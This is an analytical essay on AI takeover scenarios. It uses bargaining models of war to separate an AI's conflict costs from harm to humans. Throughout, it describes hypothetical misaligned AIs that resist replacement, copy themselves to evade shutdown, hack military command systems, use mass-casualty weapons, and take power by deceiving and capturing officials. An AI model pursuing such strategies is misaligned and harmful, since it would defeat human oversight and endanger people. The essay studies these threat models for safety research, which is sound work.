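# Low conflict costs for an AI and low harm to humans: two claims often confused

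## The two claims and the terms needed to keep them apart

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from human beings. Two claims recur in arguments by philosophers, legal scholars and AI safety researchers about how likely a takeover is and how it would go. One is that a sufficiently capable AI could take power from humanity while losing little itself. The other is that humans would come through the takeover largely unharmed. Because the first claim is about losses to the AI and the second is about losses to humans, a person can accept either one and reject the other. Yet both optimists and pessimists about AI risk move between them, often without saying so.

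In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to AI. In this model, two sides either divide a stock of resources by agreement or fight a costly war over it. Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs of roughly human power and writes that such models do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. The costs that fall are the human's. Someone who steps on an ant-hill loses nothing, risks nothing and may not even notice, while the ants lose their nest and their lives. But walking around the ant-hill also takes almost no effort, so the human's low costs do not show whether the ants will be harmed.

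The comparison also appears in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, a book extract in which Stock explores doomsday scenarios he does not believe in. He finds it plausible that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to superintelligences (AIs far beyond human ability), which could dispose of us "easily, even inadvertently". This wording combines how little effort the AI would need ("easily") with the harm to humans ("dispose of"). The ease would make the disposal possible, but something else would have to cause it.

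### Misaligned AI, takeover, disempowerment and extinction

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict, fully or partly, with what its developers or humanity want. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent. The owner would rather have an AI whose goals overlap by eighty percent, so the current one has reason to resist being replaced. Partial misalignment matters here because an AI could want to escape human control and still have some preference for people to stay alive.

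Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, gives the most careful definition of takeover. Misaligned AIs take over when they seize effectively all power by some route other than trades with humans that the AIs largely honour. The definition covers only AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. A junta's conquest of a country with obedient AI soldiers is therefore not an AI takeover, because humans hold the power at the end. Nor is it a takeover if AIs buy most of the world's assets and pay what they owe. The definition does not depend on how many people die, so a takeover that kills nobody still counts.

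Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes several things that people might mean by the word:

- Domination: AIs hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a decent life, for example to get food and shelter or to form social connections.
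- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is the sense meant here, and the one that matters for most of the takeover debate. Incapacitation counts below as harm to humans because it is partly a form of injury. People who cannot get food or shelter are badly off even if no one attacks them.

Bales also points out that many authors argue only that AIs might gain vast power, though it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose theirs. For instance, AIs that cared about human flourishing might build institutions to restrain the AIs that did not. Greenblatt's stricter definition leaves little need for that further argument, because humans have effectively no power if AIs hold effectively all of it.

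Extinction means that every human dies. For an AI takeover, Greenblatt also requires that the takeover cause the deaths within 300 years. He counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without informed consent so that they become someone radically different. A person who freely chooses to live on as a digital copy counts as alive.

These are different events, and most of them can happen without the others. Humans can lose control without a seizure of power. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a scenario in which people voluntarily hand AIs more and more authority until the AIs control the future, which could happen even if developers had aligned each AI with its user. Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI according to the forum post *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, made a similar point in 2023. He said that market incentives favor giving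 AI power, so an AI will not need to take it. Achiam has also described how AI could contribute to extinction without a takeover, if a helpful, aligned AI solved a scientific problem for its users and the solution let humans build a superweapon. AIs could also take over and leave people alive with no say in anything important, which Greenblatt thinks is more likely than extinction.

Extinction entails disempowerment, because if everyone is dead, no one has any influence. Disempowerment makes extinction more likely but not certain. Bales observes that many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard.

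### The AI's costs and the harm to people

The conflict cost to the AI, written c_A, is what the AI expects to lose by fighting. It includes the resources the AI spends, the resources the fighting destroys, and the risk of defeat. Harm to humans covers the deaths, injuries and lasting deprivation that the takeover or its aftermath causes. In models that measure this harm as a share of the contested resources, its symbol is c_H.

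The AI's conflict cost and the harm to humans differ in timing as well as in who bears them. The conflict cost is complete when the fighting ends, while harm to humans may have barely begun. A victorious AI might expand its industry so fast that it destroyed the human habitat, which could kill everyone without adding to the AI's conflict cost. This calls for a third term, the cost of keeping humans alive, for what a victorious AI gives up by letting people live. An AI might find this cost a nuisance or trivial, regardless of how easily it won.

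Some losses in a conflict fall on both the AI and humans. If fighting wrecks a power station, the AI loses something it hoped to capture and people lose their electricity. Many other losses fall on only one side. The death of a person who neither works for the AI nor threatens it is no loss to the AI, unless the AI wanted that person alive. The deletion of every copy of a hostile AI is a total loss for the AI but a relief to its human opponents. The harm that people suffer therefore can't be calculated from c_A, and all four combinations of low or high c_A and low or high human harm are possible.

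| | Low harm to humans | High harm to humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost to the AI** | An AI gains control of key computing, financial and military systems before anyone can resist, then lets people live in safety. | An AI releases a cheap weapon that kills most people within days and leaves factories and data centres intact. |
| **High cost to the AI** | An AI attempts a takeover, and humans stop it by disabling the advanced chip production on which it depends. | An AI and human states attack each other, with heavy casualties and the loss of much of what both sides wanted. |

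Published descriptions of AI conflict include examples of every combination of low or high cost to the AI and low or high harm to humans. Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power: humans can reliably control a low-power AI, a moderate-power AI risks real loss if it fights humans, and a high-power AI could reliably overpower them. To explain what it would take for conflict to cost an AI nothing, Salib and Goldstein imagine weapons that are trivially cheap to make, devastating to humans, harmless to the world's resources and too fast for any response. This example combines low cost with high harm, and the AI's losses stay small partly because the weapons kill people so quickly.

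The cell with low cost and low harm is also coherent. According to Redwood Research's notes, the takeover itself could kill the majority of people or almost no one, and Greenblatt suggests that an AI might prefer to kill fewer because it may need human allies for a transitional period. A takeover that kills few people belongs in this cell only if people also survive what the AI does afterwards.

Salib and Goldstein describe an emergency device that would cripple the world's production of cutting-edge AI chips. Using it in a conflict would be costly to the AI, which would lose something it values greatly, but mild for humans, since most ordinary computing runs on more traditional hardware. A weaker AI that rebelled and was switched off within the hour would belong in the same cell. The remaining cell is mutual attack between humans and a moderate-power AI. In Salib and Goldstein's model, this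 is the worst outcome for the world as a whole, because each side spends resources on fighting, destroys other resources and may itself be destroyed.

All four cells are possible, but they need not be equally likely. An AI's capability affects both its own conflict costs and how much harm humans suffer, so the two may well be correlated in practice. Determining whether they are, and in which direction, requires evidence about AIs and their motives as well as definitions.

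### How the wording hides the difference

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "cost of conflict", which doesn't specify who bears the cost. Goldstein's introduction lists the costs of war as money spent on guns, casualties and ruined infrastructure, without dividing them between the parties. This matters little for wars between human states, since both sides have soldiers, civilians and cities to lose, but an AI may have none of these.

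*AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses the AI's costs of conflict in some passages and humans' costs in others. When Salib and Goldstein write that an arbitrarily powerful AI would find conflict "costless", they mean costless to the AI, since the devastating weapons in the same discussion would make conflict costly for humans. They also mean the AI's cost when they propose an imperfect off-switch to "keep the cost of conflict high", and here a high cost is good because it deters attack. But when they ask how legal rights for AIs might increase danger, they answer that rights could raise the expected costs of a conflict by delaying it until the AI is stronger. Those costs fall on humans, so a high cost is bad. Each sentence is clear enough in context, but a reader who carries the phrase from one passage to another without its context could conclude that whatever makes conflict less costly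 makes people safer. That is wrong for the off-switch, which protects people by keeping the AI's cost high.

The phrase "disempower or destroy" also causes confusion. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law each side's dominant strategy, meaning its best move whatever the other side does, is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They have good reason to group the two outcomes. In their model, an "attack" by the AI is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their goals, and its reward is control of whatever resources survive. The game has the same structure whether the defeated humans are dead or merely powerless. A conclusion about this strategy therefore supports the prediction that humans would lose power, but does not show whether they would die.

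*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* includes the same two outcomes. Its summary mentions human extinction by 2100, but its four premises are about AIs that can disempower humanity and have a motive to do so, and they support the conclusion that humanity will be disempowered by 2100. An argument for extinction would need at least one more premise, about what the AIs would do with people who could no longer stop them.

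A list of questions to Joshua Achiam shows how to keep the claims separate in ordinary discussion. In a discussion of existential risk from AI, Achiam had put the probability of "everyone dead in 10 years" at one in a million. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* points out that this is a narrow prediction, which covers a world where every human is physically dead by 2032 but not one where that outcome has only become unavoidable by then. A commenter on the post asked which belief explained so small a number. Achiam might have thought that AGI, meaning AI able to match top human experts at most non-physical work, would not arrive by 2032, or that only much smarter AIs could take over and those would come later. The commenter also asked whether he expected misalignment to cause problems short of takeover, or thought a takeover plausible but unlikely to kill everyone.

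The commenter then asked separately for the probability of a "violent" misaligned takeover given AGI by 2032, defining "violent" to mean that many people die or suffer harm. This makes harm an explicit part of the question, whereas "takeover" alone would have left each reader to decide whether to assume it. The commenter thought a successful takeover probably would not kill everyone but could well kill billions, and would end human control of the future in any case.

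In effect the questions break one probability into factors. For extinction by way of takeover,

P(everyone dies) = P(AGI by 2032) × P(takeover, given AGI) × P(everyone dies, given takeover).

Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose two people both give AGI by 2032 a probability of one half, and both get one in a million for the full product, the probability of extinction. One thinks a takeover would certainly kill everyone, so must put the chance of takeover, given AGI, at two in a million. The other puts that chance at one in five, so must believe that only one takeover in 100,000 would kill everyone. They report the same probability of extinction, but the first expects humans to keep control, while the second sees a serious chance that humans will lose control and survive.

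## What counts as a cost in models of war between AIs and humans

The bargaining model of war comes from political science. It explains why wars keep happening even though they are costly, a puzzle Fearon (1995) raises in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If both sides know that fighting will be costly, they should be able to agree on roughly the division they expect the war to produce and keep what the fighting would have used up. Explaining a war therefore means explaining what prevented such an agreement. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced an intuitive model in which states seek victory.

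Fearon illustrates the idea with two people who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each person, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because the fight would cost the two people $40 in total.

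### A single share for everything the war destroys

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out a version in which two states dispute a territory of size 1 and fighting destroys a share d of its value. Goldstein applies this version to AIs and humanity. The AI wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything that survives. If the AI wins it holds 1 − d, and if it loses it holds nothing, so war is worth:

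- p(1 − d) to the AI
- (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans

The AI will accept a peaceful share only if it is at least p(1 − d). Humans keep whatever the AI doesn't get, and they want at least (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI's share can therefore be anything from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The width of this bargaining range is d, the amount that peace saves. Powell shows that if one side offers the other no more than war is worth to it, the side that makes the offer keeps all of d.

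Goldstein's text mistakenly gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d). That expression is what humans expect from war, while the upper end should be the largest share they would let the AI have. In Goldstein's example of p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the mistaken formula makes both ends 0.4, but the range should run from 0.4 to 0.6.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | AI's acceptable share | Share humans keep | AI's expected loss from destruction, pd | Humans' expected loss from destruction, (1 − p)d |
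|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 79.2% to 99.2% | 0.8% to 20.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | about 98.9% to 99.0% | about 1.0% to 1.1% | about 0.1% | 0.001% |

When the AI is almost sure to win, humans can still hope for up to a fifth of the resources if a war would destroy that much. If a war would destroy only a thousandth, the AI has little reason to offer more than the 1% that humans could expect from fighting.

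In the model, a side has a reason to fight only if war is worth more to it than its present share. Powell calls such a side dissatisfied. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI under current law as its developer's property, owning nothing. Its present share is then close to zero, so almost any chance of victory would make it dissatisfied. A peaceful deal would still exist, but humans would have to give up something to reach it.

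### Why destruction does not measure harm to people

The table's last column shows the part of the destruction that falls on humans. Humans would expect 1 − p from a war without destruction, and they expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from a war with it. The difference is (1 − p)d, which approaches zero as their defeat becomes certain. If the AI would take a power station from them anyway, they lose nothing more when the war destroys it.

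This is a reasonable way to model who ends up with the resources, but it is a bad measure of harm. For example, an AI that is certain to win a war might use a weapon that kills every person and leaves every factory standing, so d is zero. In another war that the AI is certain to win, everyone might survive while the fighting wrecks half of the world's industry, so d is 0.5. The war that kills everyone has the lower d, and humans receive a payoff of zero in both.

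Counting human lives among the contested resources would make deaths increase d, but the formula would then treat lives as something the winner acquires. Each death would reduce the AI's winnings, while people's own interest in staying alive would still carry a weight of only 1 − p, even though people don't value survival less when their side is likely to lose.

The share of resources that humans keep is also a poor measure of harm. One per cent of a large enough stock could support everyone in comfort, even though humans would have lost control of the rest.

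### A separate cost for each side

Fearon's general model avoids the problem by giving each side its own cost. War is worth p − c_A to the AI and (1 − p) − c_H to humans, so both sides would accept any split that gives the AI between p − c_A and p + c_H. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, also subtracts a separate cost from each side's chance of winning. Powell's version is the special case in which c_A = pd and c_H = (1 − p)d. When the costs are separate, c_H can include deaths and injuries whether or not the war damages the factories.

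In these models, each side's cost is a fraction of the value it places on winning everything. As Fearon notes, a side with little to gain from victory has a high cost in this sense even if it expects hardly any damage. An AI's cost, c_A, could therefore be low because it would lose little in the fighting or because it wants the resources very badly. Equal values of c_A and the humans' cost, c_H, would not mean that the AI and humans suffered equally.

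The risk of defeat is part of the AI's conflict cost in the broad sense, but here p already accounts for it. In the formula, c_A covers only what the AI spends and what it loses through destruction, because subtracting the risk of defeat again would count it twice. An AI with p = 0.9 and c_A = 0.02 expects 0.88 from war. That is 0.12 less than it would get from certain victory without conflict costs, and 0.10 of the difference comes from the chance of losing.

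An AI that dislikes gambling would give the risk even more weight. Fearon observes that two risk-averse parties would both prefer some deals to war even if fighting had no costs. Suppose an AI values a share of the resources at the square root of that share. It would accept a guaranteed quarter instead of an even chance at all of them, because both are worth 0.5 to it. This consideration disappears, along with the other costs, only for an AI so powerful that defeat is nearly impossible.

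Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.9 and its cost is 0.02. If the harm to humans, c_H, is 0.01, war is worth 0.09 to them, so they would concede up to 0.91. If c_H is 0.5, war is worth −0.4 to them, and they would concede everything to avoid it. The AI demands at least 0.88 in both cases because c_H does not appear in p − c_A, so greater harm to humans changes what they will concede but not the AI's willingness to fight.

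The AI can even benefit if war would do people more harm. Fearon shows that if one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows the other side's costs, it does best to demand the most the other side would give up to avoid fighting. Here the AI would demand 0.91 of the stock if war would hurt people slightly, and all of it if war would be a catastrophe for them. This assumes that people would survive handing everything over. If surrender were as deadly as defeat, the threat of harm would give them no reason to surrender.

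In a related result, Baliga and Sjöström find that raising the cost of fighting for both sides can make war more likely. In their model, each side may try to commit itself irrevocably to a larger share, for instance by occupying disputed land. If only one side succeeds, the other gives way, and if both succeed, they fight. When fighting costs more, the side that gives way concedes more. Both sides then have more to gain from committing and try it more often, which makes it more likely that both succeed and fight.

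Harm to humans deters the AI directly only if some of it is also a loss to the AI. The AI might care about people. If it counts a tenth of c_H as its own loss, and c_H is 0.5, its total cost rises from 0.02 to 0.07 and its minimum demand falls from 0.88 to 0.83. The AI might also need people. If human engineers keep its data centres running, their deaths reduce what it can do after the war, and that loss belongs in c_A even if the AI doesn't care about the engineers.

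c_H also differs from the harm that people would suffer. The model treats humanity as one decision-maker, so c_H is the cost as felt by whoever decides for humanity. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Salib and Goldstein describe such a split in the AI case, where a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. If the company's leaders make the decision, they may act on a c_H far below the danger to the public.

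### A game of attacking or ignoring

Salib and Goldstein's own model does not include bargaining. The AI and humans each choose to attack or to ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. To ignore is to get on with one's own goals and make no attempt to disempower the other side. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
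|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Mutual peace produces the highest total value, 6,000. But if humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack, for a total of 2,000, the lowest in the table. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to an outcome worse for both than cooperation.

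Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and they derive the order from four assumptions:

1. A successful attack is valuable, because the attacker can use resources that the other side would have consumed.
2. Attacks use up some of the value in the world.
3. Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to suffer an attack and have to defend.
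4. Mutual attacks consume more than a one-sided attack.

On their account, the costs of an attack are spending on weapons, collateral damage (some of it to resources the attacker hopes to seize), and the harm a counterattack might do to the attacker.

Changing the payoffs shows why it matters who bears a cost. Suppose that a one-sided attack by the AI would kill everyone, so the human payoff is −10,000 instead of 0. The AI's payoffs don't change, so attacking is still its better move. Humans, however, now have much more to lose by ignoring an AI that attacks, which gives them a stronger reason to attack it.

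Raising the AI's own costs, by contrast, can change its best choice. If a one-sided attack earned the AI only 2,500, it would do better to leave peaceful humans alone. If the same were true for humans, the game would become an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. If mutual attack were so ruinous that each side would rather submit, the game would be chicken, in which each attacks only if it expects the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge both alternatives but concentrate on the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape.

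They also argue that attackers would have little reason for restraint. An AI that killed only the executive trying to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people, and humans who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to strike back. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other permanently. That could greatly increase the harm to humans, because the AI would keep its own losses low by leaving people unable to respond.

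### Why costly wars still happen

The payoffs for mutual attack would fit an even fight that destroyed two thirds of a stock of 6,000 and left each side with an expected 1,000. In the bargaining model, such a fight would leave a wide range of possible deals, giving each side between one sixth and five sixths of the stock, including an equal split. Yet the AI and humans attack each other, because neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Each could get 5,000 by striking alone, so a peaceful division would have to give each at least that much to remove the temptation to strike, which would require 10,000 in total when the stock is only 6,000.

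Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may be killed. In general, peace breaks down in this way when striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than c_A + c_H.

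#### Promises that a growing AI cannot make believable

A change in relative power can cause a war even if striking first brings no advantage. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance later. The two sides divide a stock of size 1 in each of two rounds, and a war in the first round settles both. If war costs humans c_H = 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to them. In the second round, war will be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to humans, so the AI will be able to take the whole stock. Even if the AI offers humans all of the first round's stock, peace gives them only 1 in total, which is less than 1.3, so they attack.

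The AI would promise to be generous in the second round, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and does not necessarily fear an attack.

The example also shows that the harm a war would do to humans deters the humans themselves. If c_H is 0.5, fighting in the first round is worth only 0.9 to humans, so they would accept a first-round offer of the whole stock. They avoid the war but have nothing in the second round, and the AI gains power without fighting.

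Goldstein expects large shifts of this kind, because more data and computing power make AIs more capable and AIs may come to improve themselves. Some of the most obvious subjects for a deal would also change the balance of power, since agreeing to an off-switch would weaken an AI and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war, including preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of future power.

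Powell also points out a cost that many models leave out, the cost of keeping the peace. A side may prefer to fight if maintaining the forces it needs to deter attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An AI that had to guard constantly against shutdown could be in this position, and so could humans who had to keep watch over it. If so, war would be attractive to the AI as long as c_A was lower than the cost of guarding against shutdown permanently, even if c_A was above zero.

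#### Misjudged odds

The AI and humans may also disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its own chance at 0.7, humans put theirs at 0.8, and each side's cost is 0.1. The AI will not accept less than 0.6, and humans will not accept less than 0.7. These minimums add up to 1.3, so no division can satisfy both. In general, no division works if the two estimates add up to more than 1 + c_A + c_H. A high c_H can prevent this kind of war by making humans settle for less. If c_H were 0.5, humans would accept 0.3, and a deal would be possible.

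(Goldstein's test for an empty range compares the AI's estimate of p(1 − d) with the humans' estimate of 1 − p(1 − d), and it contains a slip similar to the earlier one. If both sides agreed that p was 0.9 and d was 0.2, the test would find no possible deal, though the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. The correct comparison is with the most that humans would concede, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), using their own estimate of p.)

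Goldstein gives several reasons to expect disagreement. Scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on an AI. Humans may also be overconfident. People who assume that AIs will always be docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 100% and never think of bargaining.

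Disagreement alone does not fully explain war, since two rational sides could compare what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each has reasons to bluff or hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would not have believed its claims, and revealing its plans would have helped Russia defeat them. Baliga and Sjöström report that when each side has private information about military strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

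#### Limits on how destructive a war becomes

The costs of a war depend partly on how the two sides choose to fight. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by fighting the same way as the other, so whether the war stays limited depends on what each expects the other to do.

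Human enemies have sometimes limited wars by settling on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline, or on rules about civilians. Goldstein doubts that AIs and humans could do the same, because an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory. The game gives both sides equal payoffs, so both suffer from escalation. But if the AI has nothing comparable to protect, humans can't offer to spare its cities in return for their own, and a war could become much deadlier for people at little extra cost to the AI.

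## How growing capability makes conflict cheaper for the AI, and what that does to people

The bargaining formulas treat the AI's chance of winning and its costs as fixed numbers, but both depend on what the AI can do. As AIs improve, they should be able to win more reliably, use fewer resources to win, and destroy less of what they hope to capture. Salib and Goldstein add that a war would end trade with humans, which gives an AI another reason to hold back. c_A doesn't include this lost trade, because it is a benefit the AI gives up rather than a loss from fighting, but it discourages attack in the same way.

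Greater capability can lower all of these costs. Whether more people die as a result depends on how the AI lowers them.

### The risk of defeat

An AI can make its defeat less likely by weakening the people who might defeat it. Killing them would do this, but an AI good enough at hacking could instead cut armies off from their commanders or lock engineers out of the data centres where it runs.

A more capable AI can also make itself harder to destroy. If it copied itself to servers around the world, humans would have to find and delete every copy. The copying itself would kill nobody, but it could lead to deaths if it left humans with only drastic ways to stop the AI, such as shutting down power grids that hospitals and waterworks also need.

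A capable AI may also be able to choose when to attack. Salib and Goldstein note that a side that is sure of keeping the advantage of striking first gains by waiting and planning an attack with the greatest possible impact. Better planning could let an AI disable every important command system at once without killing anyone, or release a pathogen in every large city on the same day.

A lower risk of defeat also makes attacks more likely, which can raise the expected number of deaths even if each attack becomes less deadly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fairly weak AI takes over, and that half of humanity would die if it did. Expected fatalities are then 5% of humanity. Now suppose a takeover by a stronger AI would kill only a fifth of humanity, but the chance of one is 60% because attacking is much safer for the AI. Expected fatalities rise to 12%.

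### Spending on the attack

Attackers have to pay for weapons and the expertise to use them. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI could sharply lower this cost for human terrorists, who would no longer need to recruit experts who share their cause. The cost would fall in the same way for an AI acting for itself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a post on Spanish and Portuguese conquests for the research group AI Impacts, suggests that an AI could take over without new weapons, using only better software. His examples are software for piloting military drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing military intelligence and producing propaganda. Humans have already built and paid for most of the equipment this software needs.

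An AI could win a conflict by methods that kill people or by methods that don't, so lower conflict costs do not by themselves show what will happen to humans. Killing can be cheaper than guarding at large scale, because the cost of guarding people rises with their number, while a pathogen that spreads by itself costs about the same to make whether it infects a thousand people or a billion. If AI made only weapons cheaper, killing everyone could become the cheapest way to deal with a hostile population. But AI would also make surveillance and persuasion cheaper, and software for either can be used on a billion people almost as easily as on a thousand, so a sufficiently capable AI might find it nearly as cheap to control people as to kill them.

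### The destruction of useful resources

Humans could deliberately cause some of the destruction in a war with an AI. Salib and Goldstein compare humans facing defeat to retreating armies that burn their own crops, and mention a possible "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if a takeover succeeded.

A more capable AI could reduce these losses with more selective weapons. A cyberattack that disables only missiles would spare both people and property, while a lethal pathogen would kill people and leave property intact. The AI would keep all the resources in both cases, so its interest in avoiding waste gives it no reason to prefer the cyberattack.

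The AI could also win too quickly for anyone to sabotage anything. That would save some lives, because people would not lose heating and clean water when their own side blew up the power stations. But such a fast attack would also leave people no time to take shelter or develop a vaccine.

### Lost trade with humans

Humans could sell AIs land, minerals and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein observe that this would keep the peace only until AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, trade would depend on human labour. For a while, people might do some jobs more cheaply than AIs, perhaps because robots are clumsier than human hands or because too little data exists to train AIs for certain tasks. Salib and Goldstein expect these advantages to run out eventually.

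Even then, humans could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they would give up less than the AI by doing them. Salib and Goldstein's example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she does better to pay Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it, even though Betty takes a full hour.

Alice is short of time. An AI that can copy itself would not be, but every copy needs chips and electricity. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, and which needs someone to maintain its servers. Some invented figures show how it could gain from hiring people:

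- The AI has 100 chip-hours a day, and each chip-hour finds 10 primes.
- Maintaining the servers with robots would take 10 chip-hours a day.
- Human workers could do the same maintenance in 50 hours, and they would accept medical research that takes the AI one chip-hour.

If the AI does the maintenance itself, it has 90 chip-hours left and finds 900 primes. If it hires people, it has 99 left and finds 990. It gains 90 primes a day by hiring them, and they get medicines they could not have developed themselves.

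Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as the AI improves, because the AI gives up more with each hour it spends on minor tasks. They are right if the AI improves mainly at the task it values most. Suppose it becomes ten times better at finding primes and no better at anything else. It then finds 9,000 a day without human workers and 9,900 with them, so its gain from trade rises to 900 a day.

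If the AI becomes ten times better at everything, though, the maintenance takes it only one chip-hour and the medical research a tenth of one. It finds 9,900 primes on its own and 9,990 with human help. The gain is still 90 primes, but that is now less than 1% of what the AI could find alone, down from 10%. An AI that keeps improving at everything would therefore lose less and less by ending trade, relative to what it could do alone.

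#### When people and the AI need the same thing

Comparative advantage fails if employing people uses up a resource the AI is short of. Suppose the AI has plenty of chips but only 100 units of electricity a day, and it can find 10 primes with each unit. Its robots need 10 units for maintenance. Human workers would need 30 units to grow their food and heat their homes. The AI finds 900 primes if it does the work itself and 700 if it supports the workers.

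Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect people in this situation. The AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". But they also suggest that a powerful enough AI might end the shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. Chips might then become its scarcest resource, and people don't need advanced chips to live. So they expect the AI's needs will generally be less likely to conflict with human life as it becomes more powerful.

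That may be too optimistic. An AI short of chips would want more chip factories, which need electricity, water and land. Its demand could grow as fast as the supply, and it could soon be competing with people again.

#### Trade compared with conquest

The examples so far compare trade with no dealings at all, but an AI could also take what it wants. If it conquered the workers, it could seize their land and power stations and force them to keep maintaining the servers. Salib and Goldstein reply that war kills the very people the AI would want to trade with. This is a good reply if the war kills indiscriminately, but a weaker one if the AI can choose whom to spare, because it may need only a few people. The 50 hours of maintenance in the example would take about six people working an eight-hour day.

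As an AI needs less human labour, it loses less by killing the workers. This loss helps protect people, and it can disappear even if the AI has no particular reason to want anyone dead. Its disappearance is dangerous mainly when the AI also has a motive to kill people, such as competition for electricity.

| The AI's cost | How capability lowers it | How more people could die | How fewer people could die |
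|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of defeat | Better planning and hacking, and copies on many servers | The AI kills those who might resist, or attacks when it would otherwise have held back | The AI disables weapons and communications and has no need to kill their users |
| Spending on the attack | Cheaper weapons and expertise, and software that uses existing equipment | Mass killing becomes cheaper than guarding people | Surveillance and persuasion become cheap enough to replace force |
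| Destruction of useful resources | More selective weapons and a quicker victory | Weapons kill people and spare property, with no time to take shelter | Cities, farms and power stations survive, and people can still use them |
| Lost trade | AIs and robots replace human workers | The AI loses nothing by killing people it once needed | No direct effect, though the AI might also end shortages that would have led to conflict |

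### An AI that can attack at almost no cost

Salib and Goldstein imagine an arbitrarily powerful AI with cheap, fast and lethal weapons that leave the world's resources intact. All four costs in the table would be trivial for this AI. It would be confident of victory, the risk of humans destroying it would be negligible, and its attack would spare even the resources that humans might try to ruin when they were about to lose.

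Salib and Goldstein add that an all-powerful AI would have no use for trade, since it would be better than humans at every task and could do unlimited work. Such an AI would gain most by "squashing the useless humans" and taking their resources. If the first AIs that humans consider for legal rights are this powerful, Salib and Goldstein think the decision will make no difference, because "We are dead either way."

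The deaths in this scenario follow from the weapons it describes, not from the AI's low cost of victory. Other weapons would serve the AI just as well. If it took over every military computer in the world before anyone noticed, its attack would cost it just as little, and nobody would have to die.

In Salib and Goldstein's most extreme case, the AI never runs short of time, computing power or energy, however much it does, so it would gain nothing by trading with humans or by robbing them. People would be in more danger from an AI that could win easily and still wanted more energy or land. Salib and Goldstein allow for this kind of AI too, since they treat the ability to win without risk and the absence of any shortage as separate conditions.

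### Taking power by persuasion

Political influence could use up as little of the AI's resources as a perfect weapon would. Suppose an AI gives such good advice that presidents, ministers and generals stop making decisions without it. It could then influence appointments and control what leaders learn about their own governments. By the time anyone tried to remove it, most of the officials they needed might be loyal to the AI or dependent on it. The AI would have used some computing time and destroyed nothing. If the AI gained this position through deception and then used it to seize effectively all power, that would be a takeover.

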